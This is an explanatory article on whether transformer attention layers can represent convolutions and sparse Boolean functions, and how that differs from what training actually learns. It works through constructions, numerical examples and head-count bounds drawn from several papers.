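# Whether attention layers can compute convolutions and sparse functions, and what trained transformers actually learn

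## What convolution and attention do, and what it means to represent a function

Convolutional neural networks and transformers are two kinds of neural network. Neural networks are layered functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, and most current machine learning uses them. A convolutional network computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input, and for years it was the usual choice for recognising images. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which can update each part of the input using information from every other part. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it almost unchanged to images.

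With suitable weights, attention can compute any convolution, and with a small extra network it can compute any function of a few of its inputs. Whether training finds such weights is a separate question.

### Convolution

A convolution applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the input. On a sequence of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_T$, a kernel that covers the offsets −1, 0 and 1 gives

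$$y_t = w_{-1}\,x_{t-1} + w_0\,x_t + w_1\,x_{t+1}.$$

With the kernel (−1, 0, 1), each output is the right-hand neighbour minus the left-hand one. For the input 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, the outputs at positions 2 to 5 are 0, 5, 5, 0. The output is large where the input jumps and zero where it is flat, so this kernel is a crude edge detector. The kernel extends past the sequence at both ends, and the usual remedy is to pad the input with zeros.

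For an image, $X_{i,j}$ is the vector of channels (red, green and blue, say) at pixel $(i,j)$, and the kernel holds one matrix $W_{\delta_1,\delta_2}$ for each offset:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(X)_{i,j} = \sum_{(\delta_1,\delta_2)} X_{i+\delta_1,\,j+\delta_2}\, W_{\delta_1,\delta_2}.$$

For a K×K kernel with K odd, both offsets run from −(K−1)/2 to (K−1)/2, which makes K² offsets in all.

The formula restricts the output to depend only on pixels inside the K×K window, which is called locality, and it uses the same weights at every position. A 3×3 kernel from 3 channels to 64 therefore has 1,728 weights whether the image is 32 pixels wide or 3,000, and an object that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place, a property known as translation equivariance. Locality is a disadvantage when the output depends on how distant parts of the input relate. Vaswani and colleagues point out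 that connecting all pairs of positions in a sequence of length n takes a stack of roughly n/k ordinary convolutional layers with kernel width k.

### Attention

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that stand for words or pieces of an image. An attention head replaces each token by a weighted average of transformed tokens. It has three weight matrices, for "queries", "keys" and "values", and computes

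$$s_{t,u} = \frac{(x_t W_Q)\cdot(x_u W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{t,u} = \frac{e^{s_{t,u}}}{\sum_v e^{s_{t,v}}}, \qquad y_t = \sum_u a_{t,u}\, x_u W_V.$$

The score $s_{t,u}$ measures how well the query of token t matches the key of token u, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the largest weight to 0.99995. In exact arithmetic a softmax weight never reaches 0 or 1, so a head can put all its weight on a single token only in the limit of very large scores.

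Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the slopes that training follows, become extremely small. The training signal may therefore be weakest when attention is sharply focused, which is the case that is convenient in proofs.

A layer usually runs several heads side by side (eight in the original transformer), joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results. A small feedforward network then processes each token separately with the same weights, which makes it a pair of convolutions with a kernel of size 1.

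These formulas don't depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Information about position must be supplied separately. An absolute positional encoding adds a vector $p_t$ to the token at position t before attention begins. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of different frequencies and found that learned vectors did about equally well. With this encoding, the score contains the product of $(x_t + p_t)W_Q$ and $(x_u + p_u)W_K$, which expands into four terms. All four use the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and only one depends on position alone.

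A relative positional encoding enters the score as a function of the offset between two tokens. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, proposed it for translation, where it beat absolute positions by 1.3 points on the BLEU quality score from English to German and by 0.3 from English to French. In a simple version common in vision models, the score becomes

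$$s_{t,u} = \frac{(x_t W_Q)\cdot(x_u W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_{u-t},$$

with one trainable number b per offset. Set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero and only b remains. The head now performs positional attention, with weights that depend on where tokens are and not on what they contain, and this is the ingredient from which attention can build a convolution.

### Images as patches

Attention compares all pairs of tokens, so treating each pixel as a token requires a lot of computation. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, which form about 2.5 billion pairs. The vision transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead cuts the image into square patches of P×P pixels, so an H×W image becomes $N = HW/P^2$ tokens. With P = 16, the same image has 196 tokens and about 38,000 pairs. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a token, the model adds a learned absolute position vector to each token,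 and an ordinary transformer processes the resulting tokens.

ViT keeps very little of the convolutional design. Its feedforward networks are local and translation equivariant, but its attention layers are global, and at initialization the position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn the layout of the image from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues linked this to their results, in which models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size. After pre-training on 303 million images, the largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network pre-trained on the same data.

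### Sparse functions

A function f of T inputs is sparse if its value depends on only s of them, with s much smaller than T. For strings of bits, this means there is a set I of s positions and a function g of s bits such that $f(b) = g(b_I)$ for every string b, where $b_I$ consists of the bits of b at those positions.

AND and parity come up repeatedly as examples. AND is 1 when all the relevant bits are 1. Parity, also called XOR, is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Let T = 8 and I = {2, 5, 7}. The string 01101001 has ones at positions 2 and 5 and a zero at position 7, so AND and parity are both 0. Flipping bit 7 makes both 1, while flipping bit 1, which is not in I, changes neither. Flipping any relevant bit always changes parity but usually leaves AND unchanged.

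Each output of a convolution also depends on few inputs, but those inputs are next to each other and shift with the output's position. The positions in I are fixed and can be anywhere in the string. A learner that does not know I has to find it among all sets of s positions, and for s = 3 and T = 400 there are 10,586,800 of them.

### Four claims about a network and a function

"Transformers can compute f" may mean any of several things. Write $N_\theta$ for the network with weights θ. The claim that f is representable is this:

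> There is a weight setting θ such that $N_\theta(x) = f(x)$ for every input x.

Many theorems ask only for agreement up to a small error. Either way, a single suitable point is enough, however isolated it may be, in a space that has 86 million dimensions for the smallest of the three ViT models. The claim that f is learnable is about a different point:

Training starts from a random initialization, uses m random examples, and returns weights $\hat\theta$. With high probability, $N_{\hat\theta}(x) = f(x)$ on all but a small fraction of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples.

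This can become false if someone changes the learning rate, the initialization or the data. None of these appears in the statement of representability.

An intermediate claim is that a small number of examples contains enough information to identify f. In its strong form, any weight setting of bounded size that fits the examples will also be nearly right on new ones. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved a bound of this kind for transformers in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, where the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of T. The bound applies to every such weight setting but doesn't provide a method for finding one.

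Parity shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose the label is the parity of three hidden bits out of 400. Every wrong set of three gives the right label on a random string half the time, so after 40 examples the chance that even one wrong set fits them all is about 1 in 100,000. In principle, then, 40 examples are enough to identify the hidden bits. Yet, as Edelman and colleagues recall, methods that work from averages over the data, such as batch gradient descent, need on the order of $T^s$ steps, which is 64 million for $T = 400$ and $s = 3$.

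The fourth claim is that the trained network still behaves like f on new inputs, including longer strings or images from another source. Success on the training distribution does not guarantee this. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, discuss earlier experiments in which the original transformer struggled with inputs longer than those in training, although transformers exist that handle every length correctly. As they point out, the two findings do not contradict each other.

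Training cannot make a transformer compute a function it is unable to represent, and it may not learn every function it can represent. Pérez and colleagues proved that without positional encodings, a transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input. It must therefore give the same answer for ab and aabb, so no training procedure can teach it to distinguish an odd number of a's from an even number. Adding positional encodings removes this obstacle, but the theorem doesn't establish what a transformer with them will learn.

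It is harder to draw conclusions from positive results. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved that a ViT layer with relative positional encoding can express any convolution, and concluded that ViT's weak results on small datasets come mainly from poor generalization rather than a lack of expressive power. For the layers it covers, the theorem rules out an inability to express convolutions as the explanation, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. The construction also doesn't apply to the original ViT, which uses absolute encodings.

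### What universality theorems prove

The broadest representation results concern nearly all functions. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that transformers with trainable positional encodings can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded, closed domain to within any error ε > 0. The error is averaged over the domain, so it can be large on a tiny region. Each layer can have just two attention heads of size one and four hidden units in the feedforward network.

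The proof builds a lookup table. Feedforward layers round the input to a grid of spacing δ. Attention layers then give every token a number that identifies both the token and its whole sequence, so the "I" in "I am happy" and the "I" in "I am Bob" get different numbers. More feedforward layers map each number to the desired output. For n tokens of dimension d, the table requires on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers. Ten one-dimensional tokens with a spacing of 0.1 would need about 100 billion layers. Yun and colleagues showed that this exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions, and they doubted that practical transformers, which have fixed depth, implement such mappings exactly.

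Pérez and colleagues showed how to build, for every Turing machine, a transformer that simulates it, which is a result about computation rather than approximation. A Turing machine is the standard abstract computer, a controller with finitely many states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The transformer produces one output token per machine step. Each token records the machine's state and current symbol, and attention retrieves whatever the machine last wrote on the tape cell it visits next. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough.

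The proof requires unlimited numerical precision and "hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest score, and the result fails at fixed precision. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, have since proved completeness with ordinary softmax attention for transformers that write out intermediate steps, using relative positional encoding to cover arbitrary languages. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) stress in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that small choices like these matter throughout the field.

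Knowing that a class of networks can approximate nearly any function gives little help in predicting which function training will return. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. A thousand labelled examples leave 1,047,576 strings unlabelled, so $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ different Boolean functions fit the data perfectly, and a universal class contains an approximation to every one. Which one training returns depends on the initialization, the training procedure and which functions the architecture makes easier to reach. Universality cannot explain differences between architectures either, since plain feedforward networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer are also universal.

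Theorists know this. Pérez and colleagues observed that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of the later work as largely detached from learnability and tries to turn one family of representation results into bounds on the number of examples needed for learning.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) made the same complaint in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, that "universality results do not reveal how a machine solves a task". They therefore looked for an explicit way to construct a convolution within a single attention layer, and separately trained networks on images to see what the heads did. Their proof extends easily to one-dimensional sequences such as text or audio, but they ran no experiments on those and claimed only that attention has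 the capacity to convolve them.

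## How attention weights can be set to compute a convolution

A convolution is a sum of shifted copies of its input, each multiplied by its own weights. For the kernel (−1, 0, 1), the output is a copy in which every position holds its right-hand neighbour, minus a copy in which every position holds its left-hand neighbour. An attention head that puts all its weight on the token at one fixed offset produces one such copy, so a layer with one head for each offset can produce all of them. Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a layer's weights can be set to point each head at its offset and to combine the copies.

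### One head for each offset

In their proof every pixel is a token. Write $W^h$ for the product of head h's value matrix and its block of the output matrix. Leaving out a constant bias, the output at pixel q is

$$y_q = \sum_h \Big(\sum_k a^h_{q,k}\, x_k\Big) W^h.$$

Suppose head h puts weight 1 on the pixel at offset $\Delta_h$ from q and weight 0 on all others. The inner sum collapses to a single pixel, and

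$$y_q = \sum_h x_{q+\Delta_h} W^h.$$

This formula has the same form as a convolution, with $W^h$ in place of the kernel matrix for offset $\Delta_h$. A layer with K² heads, one for each offset of a K×K kernel, therefore reproduces the convolution on every input when each $W^h$ equals the matching kernel matrix.

It remains to point each head at its offset. Cordonnier and colleagues use a relative score with four terms, three of which involve the content of the pixels. Setting the query and key weights to zero removes those three and leaves the product $v \cdot r_\delta$, where $r_\delta$ is a vector that encodes the offset $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ and v is a vector that belongs to the head. They choose

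$$r_\delta = (\|\delta\|^2,\ \delta_1,\ \delta_2), \qquad v = -\alpha\,(1,\ -2\Delta_1,\ -2\Delta_2),$$

which gives

$$v\cdot r_\delta = -\alpha\big(\|\delta\|^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot\Delta\big) = -\alpha\,\|\delta-\Delta\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every pixel the head might attend to, so the softmax cancels it. The rest falls off with the squared distance from the target Δ, so the attention weights form a bell-shaped bump around Δ. As α grows, the weight on the target tends to 1 and all other weights tend to 0. Three numbers, Δ₁, Δ₂ and α, fully describe a head's attention pattern. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) calls Δ the "center of attention" and α the "locality strength". The networks in *ConViT* (2021) start training from a setting like this.

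The squared term is essential because without it the score is a straight line in the offset, and a straight line over an interval has its maximum at one end. ALiBi, a relative encoding common in language models, has this form because it lowers the score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) proved in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* that a single head with such position scores, seeing only the current token and earlier ones, can never give its highest score to the previous token or to any other token strictly between the first and the current one. A relative encoding must therefore allow a peak at every offset in the kernel, and a quadratic is a simple function that does.

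### A kernel of size 3 with numbers

On a one-dimensional sequence, the encoding needs only two numbers, δ² and δ. An example is the head for the right-hand neighbour, with Δ = 1, on a sequence long enough that its ends don't matter.

| Offset δ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at α = 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Weight at α = 1 | 0.010 | 0.208 | 0.564 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| Weight at α = 10 | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻¹⁷ |

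At α = 1 the head puts only 0.56 of its weight on the intended token. At α = 10 it puts 0.9999 there.

Three heads with centres −1, 0 and 1 and value weights −1, 0 and 1 can approximate the edge detector (−1, 0, 1). If the input is a long run of zeros followed by a long run of fives, the exact convolution gives 5 at the last zero and the first five, and 0 everywhere else. With α = 1, the six outputs around the jump are 0.05, 1.09, 3.86, 3.86, 1.09 and 0.05. With α = 10, every output is within 0.0003 of the exact value.

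The blurred result at α = 1 is still a convolution, because each head applies the same weights around every position, but its kernel is wider and smoother than intended. The response to the jump adds up to 10 in both cases, and low α only spreads it out. On an image the blur is stronger, because the weight on the target pixel is the product of a horizontal and a vertical factor. This product is about 0.32 at α = 1 and 0.9998 at α = 10.

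No finite α gives the exact convolution in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest that α = 46 is enough for hard attention because the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. This is slightly off, because at α = 46 the weight on the nearest other position is e⁻⁴⁶, or about 10⁻²⁰, which the format can still store. Rounding that weight to zero takes an α of about 104. The error hardly matters in practice, because adding a term of size 10⁻²⁰ to a number of ordinary size leaves the stored number unchanged.

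The ends of the sequence need separate treatment. At the last position, the head with Δ = 1 has no right-hand neighbour to attend to, but its weights must still sum to one. For large α, nearly all of the weight goes to the nearest available token, which is the last token itself. In the example above, the layer outputs 5 − 5 = 0 at the final position, while a convolution padded with zeros outputs 0 − 5 = −5. Adding ⌊K/2⌋ zeros on each side of the input before the attention layer and cropping the result afterwards fixes this.

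The same construction works for two common variants of convolution. A dilated convolution skips pixels, so a 3×3 kernel might cover the offsets −2, 0 and 2 in each direction, and the heads can use those offsets as their centres. A strided convolution computes only every second or third output, which is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by a fixed step that discards the other outputs.

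### Convolutions that cross patch boundaries

The tokens in a vision transformer are patches rather than pixels. The construction above still works on the grid of patches, but a 3×3 kernel over 16×16-pixel patches combines whole patches and covers 48×48 pixels. A convolution of the original image combines individual pixels, and near the edge of a patch some of those pixels belong to neighbouring patches. Li and colleagues solved this by having the heads fetch entire neighbouring patches and using the output matrix to select the pixels.

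A small case shows how. Cut a sequence into patches of four numbers and apply (−1, 0, 1) to the patch $(x_5, x_6, x_7, x_8)$. The outputs are

$$x_6 - x_4,\quad x_7 - x_5,\quad x_8 - x_6,\quad x_9 - x_7.$$

The four outputs for the current patch require $x_4$ from the previous patch and $x_9$ from the next. Three heads copy the previous, current and next patches, and the layer joins the copies into a list of twelve numbers, $x_1$ to $x_{12}$. Each output is a fixed linear combination of these numbers, so a 12×4 output matrix can compute all four. Its first column has −1 in the row for $x_4$, 1 in the row for $x_6$ and 0 elsewhere. The same matrix works for every patch because a convolution applies the same weights at every position.

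In two dimensions, a K×K kernel reaches (K−1)/2 pixels beyond the edge of a patch, which takes it into ⌈(K−1)/2P⌉ further patches on each side. The number of heads is therefore

$$N_H = \Big(2\Big\lceil \frac{K-1}{2P}\Big\rceil + 1\Big)^2.$$

For patches of one pixel this equals K², as in the pixel construction. For any kernel larger than 1×1 with K below 2P, it equals 9, counting the patch itself and its eight neighbours. With P = 16, nine heads are enough for both a 3×3 kernel and a 31×31 kernel.

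The output matrix needs far more entries than the convolution has weights. A 3×3 convolution from three channels to three has 81 weights. Nine heads that each carry a full 16×16 patch with three channels deliver 6,912 numbers, and the output has 768, so the output matrix has 5,308,416 entries. Each of the 81 kernel weights appears in it 256 times, once for every pixel of the patch, and the remaining entries are zero. A convolutional layer stores each weight once, whereas the copies in the attention layer are separate numbers that can come to differ. If the attention depends only on relative position, moving an object by a whole patch moves the response by a whole patch whatever the entries are, but moving it by a single pixel moves the response by a single pixel only if the copies are equal.

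### How many heads are necessary

K² heads are enough for pixels, but some kernels need fewer. A blur that averages a 3×3 window in every channel needs only one head, which spreads its attention evenly over the nine pixels. The edge detector needs two because its middle weight is zero.

Most kernels allow no such reduction in the number of heads, as Li and colleagues proved using matrix rank. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. Consider a convolution with one output channel and write its kernel as a matrix with K² rows, one for each offset, and d columns, one for each input channel. A head with fixed attention weights multiplies the same value vector by a different number at each offset, so it contributes a matrix of rank one, and the sum over $N_H$ heads has rank at most $N_H$. Some kernels have rank min(K², d), and no layer with fewer heads than that can compute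 them.

The bound remains strong for raw colour pixels, where d is only 3, if we count all output channels together. A 3×3 kernel from 3 channels to 64 then becomes a matrix with 9 rows and 192 columns, which has rank 9 for almost every choice of weights.

*On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (2023) proves that one attention head with purely positional scores can express one channel of a convolution with a kernel as long as the sequence. This is consistent with the bound, because with a single input channel and a single output channel the kernel is a matrix with one column, so its rank is at most one. Ordinary softmax weights are all positive, so a kernel with both positive and negative entries needs a second head whose output is subtracted from that of the first.

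Li and colleagues' proof treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, whereas real heads can also respond to content. One might hope that content-dependent attention makes up for missing heads. It does not, as a short argument shows. Suppose a layer equals a convolution on every input, and replace the input X by εX for a small number ε. The convolution's output shrinks by the factor ε. In the attention layer, dividing the output by ε leaves

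$$\sum_h \sum_k a^h_{q,k}(\varepsilon X)\, x_k\, W^h.$$

As ε goes to zero, the content-dependent terms in the scores also go to zero, and the attention weights approach the values that the positional term alone produces. The sum must equal the convolution of X for every ε, so this must also hold in the limit, where attention is purely positional and the rank argument applies.

This argument applies to exact equality, and to approximation if the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the input. It doesn't rule out that a layer with too few heads could come close on inputs of ordinary size and fail near zero. But eight purely positional heads stay at least a fixed distance from a rank-9 kernel, however large their scores become, because a sequence of rank-8 matrices cannot converge to a rank-9 matrix.

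Computing a convolution on patches requires at least nine heads for any kernel of size 3×3 or more. The proof considers pairs of pixels, one at position p in the output patch and one at position q in the source patch. Moving the source patch over by one patch moves q by P pixels, so if P is at least K, at most one of the nine possible source patches places q inside the window around p. In a table of kernel weights with a row for each pair and a column for each of the nine patches, every row therefore has at most one non-zero entry. Each of the nine patches contributes some pixel, so if the kernel has no zeros, every column has a non-zero entry. The table then has rank 9, and eight heads can produce at most rank 8.

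Nine heads are therefore necessary and sufficient in the usual range of sizes. A 5×5 convolution takes 25 heads on pixels and nine on patches, a difference Li and colleagues call head efficiency. But each of the nine heads has to carry a whole patch, so the number of heads is a poor measure of the resources needed.

### The conditions in real models

ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original vision transformers, has 12 heads in each attention layer, which is enough to express any 3×3 convolution of the image. DeiT-small, a later and smaller model, has six, which is too few to express all of them.

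The condition on head width is harder to meet. Li and colleagues assume that every head is at least as wide as the whole layer, and Cordonnier and colleagues need heads as wide as the number of output channels. Standard transformers divide the layer's width among the heads. ViT-Base has a width of 768 and heads of 64 dimensions, so each head's matrix $W^h$ has rank at most 64, while a general kernel matrix from 768 channels to 768 has rank 768. Cordonnier and colleagues advise making every head full width, and each head in their image models had 400 dimensions, the width of the layer. Li and colleagues used nine heads of 768 dimensions in their training experiments. The value and output matrices of such a layer hold 10.6 million weights, compared with 1.2 million in a ViT-Base layer.

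A 3×3 convolution doesn't need full-width heads. A patch to the left or right contributes one column of 16 pixels, which is 48 numbers with three channels, and a patch at a corner contributes one pixel, or three numbers. Eight heads of 64 dimensions can therefore carry what the eight neighboring patches contribute. Only the central patch needs all 768 of its numbers, which can be split among twelve more heads of 64 dimensions. That makes twenty heads, eight more than ViT-Base has. For a convolution over the coarser grid of patches, nine of ViT-Base's twelve heads could express any 3×3 convolution with at most 64 output channels, if their positional scores could peak at the right patches.

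The layer must also be wide enough to hold the output. A convolution with $D_{out}$ output channels produces $P^2 D_{out}$ numbers for each patch, so at P = 16 a layer of width 768 can hold exactly three channels. The 3×3 kernel from 3 channels to 64 would need a width of 16,384. For a model of ordinary size, the theorem therefore covers operations that turn one colour image into another, such as blurring or sharpening, but not the first layer of a typical convolutional network, which turns three channels into dozens at nearly full resolution.

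How large the positional scores must be depends on the encoding. Li and colleagues use one trainable bias for each offset and set it to M for the intended offset and 0 for the rest. With N tokens, the weight on the intended one is

$$\frac{e^M}{e^M + N - 1}.$$

To put 99% of the weight on the chosen token among N tokens, the bias M must equal ln(99(N−1)), which is about 9.9 for 196 patches and 15.4 for the 50,176 pixels of the same image. A bias of 5 gives that token 43% of the weight among 196 tokens and 0.3% among 50,176. Because the required bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, even very long inputs need only moderate values, and Li and colleagues note that M = 40 is exact up to machine precision. The quadratic score doesn't have to grow with the number of tokens, because it penalises distant tokens more than near ones. When the scores are too small, the quadratic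 score blurs the image locally, while the single bias mixes in a little of the average of the whole image.

That average is a problem at the borders. At the right edge, a head that should attend to the patch on the right has no patch to attend to. All of its scores are then zero, so it returns the mean of all 196 patches. In a 14×14 grid, this kind of error can affect the 52 patches on the border. Surrounding the image with a ring of zero patches fixes it, as zero padding does for pixels.

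The theorems describe the attention layer alone, but a transformer combines it with a residual connection and layer normalization. The residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. The heads can compensate by computing the desired convolution minus the identity, which is itself a convolution. Layer normalization is a bigger problem, because ViT uses it to rescale every token to a standard size before attention. Doubling the brightness of an image then leaves the input to the heads almost unchanged, although a convolution's output should double. A complete ViT block can therefore imitate a convolution only to the extent that its tokens have similar scales before normalization.

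### Absolute encodings and the shift lemma

The original ViT also fails the condition on encodings, because it uses absolute encodings. The proof by Li and colleagues requires a positional term that remains in the score when the query and key matrices are zero, but with absolute encodings the whole score is then zero.

This limits one construction and does not prove that attention with absolute encodings cannot compute a convolution. If content and position occupy different coordinates of the token, the query and key matrices can read only the position coordinates. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) uses this to prove that a single head can approximate a shift by any number of places. In the paper, the first layer of a transformer for text uses such shifts to collect the preceding few tokens, but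 convolutions are also built from shifts by fixed offsets.

Their encoding represents position t by A pairs of numbers,

$$q_{a,t} = \Big(\sin\frac{t}{T^{a/A}},\ \cos\frac{t}{T^{a/A}}\Big), \qquad a = 1,\dots,A,$$

where T is the length of the sequence. Each pair is a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand, and the hands turn at different speeds. Moving back by r places turns each hand by a fixed angle that does not depend on t. A rotation matrix therefore converts the encoding of t into the encoding of t − r, and the product of the query and key matrices can contain one such rotation for each pair. With an overall factor B, the score between the current token t and another token s becomes

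$$B\sum_{a=1}^{A}\cos\frac{s-(t-r)}{T^{a/A}}.$$

Every cosine equals 1 when s = t − r, so the intended token gets the highest possible score, BA. For any other token, at least one hand points in a clearly different direction, and Kong and colleagues show that the token's score is lower by at least $B/(3T^{2/A})$. The fast hands separate neighbouring positions, and the slow hands separate distant positions where the fast hands coincide.

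The number of hands determines how large the weights must be. With a single slow hand, neighbouring positions have almost the same encoding, and the guaranteed gap is only B/(3T²). With at least 2 ln T hands, the gap is at least B/(3e), whatever the length. If content values lie between −1 and 1, setting B = 9(ln T)² then keeps the error in every coordinate below $2T^{1-\ln T}$. For T = 196, 11 hands and a factor B of about 251 give an error below 10⁻⁹. With one hand, B would have to be about 3.2 million for the same bound to guarantee this accuracy.

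A set of such heads, one for each offset, computes a one-dimensional convolution without any relative encoding if each head's value matrix is the kernel matrix for its offset. The result is accurate wherever the shifted position exists, so the ends need padding as before. For an image, one set of hands can encode the row and another the column, and their scores are added. A 14×14 grid needs six hands for each direction, with two coordinates per hand, or 24 coordinates in total.

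ViT's position vectors are trainable, so they could take these values. But a 16×16 colour patch has 768 numbers, which is the full width of ViT-Base, so reserving 24 coordinates for position means discarding a small part of the image.

By the lemma, a suitable head exists, but fitting can produce a different one. Han and colleagues fitted the positional scores of a single head to a target pattern at one sequence length, then evaluated the same scores on longer sequences. With sinusoidal encodings, some settings keep attention at a fixed offset at every length, but fitting at the original length did not find them.

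## How attention weights can be set to compute a function of a few inputs

A convolution head attends to a fixed offset from the current token, but for a sparse function the heads must attend to the same s positions every time. Absolute position vectors suit this task because a head can pick out a position by its vector, though Li and colleagues could not use them in their convolution proof. An attention layer collects the s relevant bits, and a feedforward network after it computes the function g of those bits. Edelman and colleagues proved that this combination can compute any sparse Boolean function, and they bounded the size of the weights.

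### Selecting the positions

Let the token at position t be $x_t = e_{b_t} + p_t$, where $e_0$ and $e_1$ represent the two possible values of the bit $b_t$ and $p_t$ is a position vector of length one. Suppose for now that all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The layer also receives an extra token that carries no bit, and the network computes its answer from the output at that token.

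In the simplest version of the construction, queries and keys are single numbers. The key matrix turns the position vector of every relevant position into 1 and everything else into 0. The query matrix turns the extra token into a number c. The score is therefore c at the s relevant positions and 0 at the other T − s, and the softmax gives

$$a_t = \frac{e^c}{s\,e^c + T - s}\ \text{ for } t \in I, \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{s\,e^c + T - s}\ \text{ for } t \notin I.$$

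(The formulas leave out the extra token's weight on itself, which acts like the weight on one more irrelevant position.) The value matrix maps $e_1$ to 1 and everything else to 0, so the head's output u is a weighted average of the bits. For large c, nearly all the weight is spread evenly over the relevant positions, so u is close to k/s, where k is the number of ones among the relevant bits.

Perpendicular position vectors need one dimension per position. For long sequences, nearly perpendicular vectors need far fewer. If the inner product of any two position vectors is at most 1/(4s) in absolute value, slightly adjusting the key weights for the s relevant positions can keep every relevant score at exactly c and every other score below c/3. Vectors with random entries of equal size and random sign have this property with positive probability once they have $64\,s^2\ln T$ dimensions. For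 three relevant positions out of a million, that is about 8,000 dimensions. For three out of 400, the formula gives about 3,500, while perpendicular vectors need only 400.

### AND and parity of three bits

Take T = 8 and I = {2, 5, 7} as before, and set c = ln 24, so that $e^c = 24$. The head gives each relevant position a weight of 24/77 and each of the five others a weight of 1/77. The string 01101001 has relevant ones at positions 2 and 5 and irrelevant ones at positions 3 and 8, so

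$$u = \frac{24 + 24 + 1 + 1}{77} = \frac{50}{77} \approx 0.65.$$

Flipping bit 7 raises u to 74/77, or 0.96. Flipping bit 1 changes it by only 1/77. The irrelevant bits can add anything from 0 to 5/77, so each count k of relevant ones produces a small range of averages:

| Relevant ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest u | 0 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Highest u | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1 |
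| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ranges don't overlap, so u determines the count k, which is enough to compute both AND (whether k equals 3) and parity (whether k is odd).

The feedforward network has to turn each range into a single number. Two hidden units of the common kind that outputs max(0, z) can form a ramp,

$$r_{a,b}(u) = \frac{\max(0, u-a) - \max(0, u-b)}{b-a},$$

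which is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from b onwards. AND is one ramp, placed in the gap between two ones and three, with a = 53/77 and b = 72/77. Parity has to go up, down and up again, which takes three ramps:

$$\text{parity} = r_{5/77,\,24/77}(u) - r_{29/77,\,48/77}(u) + r_{53/77,\,72/77}(u).$$

Each ramp is flat over all four ranges, so the output is exactly right for all 256 strings even though softmax weights are never exactly zero. Parity needs six hidden units, while AND needs two. This is the only difference in representing the two functions, although parity is much harder to learn by gradient descent.

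### Where the logarithm comes from

Each irrelevant position receives only a little weight, but there are many of them. Two neighbouring counts stay apart on every string only if the irrelevant bits together have less influence than a single relevant bit. In terms of the weights above, this means $T - s < e^c$, or

$$c > \ln(T-s).$$

With three relevant positions out of 400, the score c must exceed 5.98 to determine from the average how many of the three inputs are 1. At c = 5, the 397 irrelevant positions together hold 47% of the weight. The average then lies between 0 and 0.47 if none of the relevant inputs is 1, and between 0.18 and 0.65 if one is, so an average of 0.3 could come from either case. Setting c = ln(Ts), which is 7.09, reduces the weight on irrelevant positions to 10%, and the ranges for zero, one, two and three ones no longer overlap. A convolution head with one bias per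 offset needs large scores for the same reason.

Edelman and colleagues describe how large the weights must be in terms of norms, which measure the overall size of a matrix. The query matrix needs a norm of order log(Ts), since it contains c. The key, value and output matrices need norms of order s. If the function depends only on the count, the feedforward weights grow as a power of s, because there are at most s ramps and each must rise within a gap of roughly 1/s.

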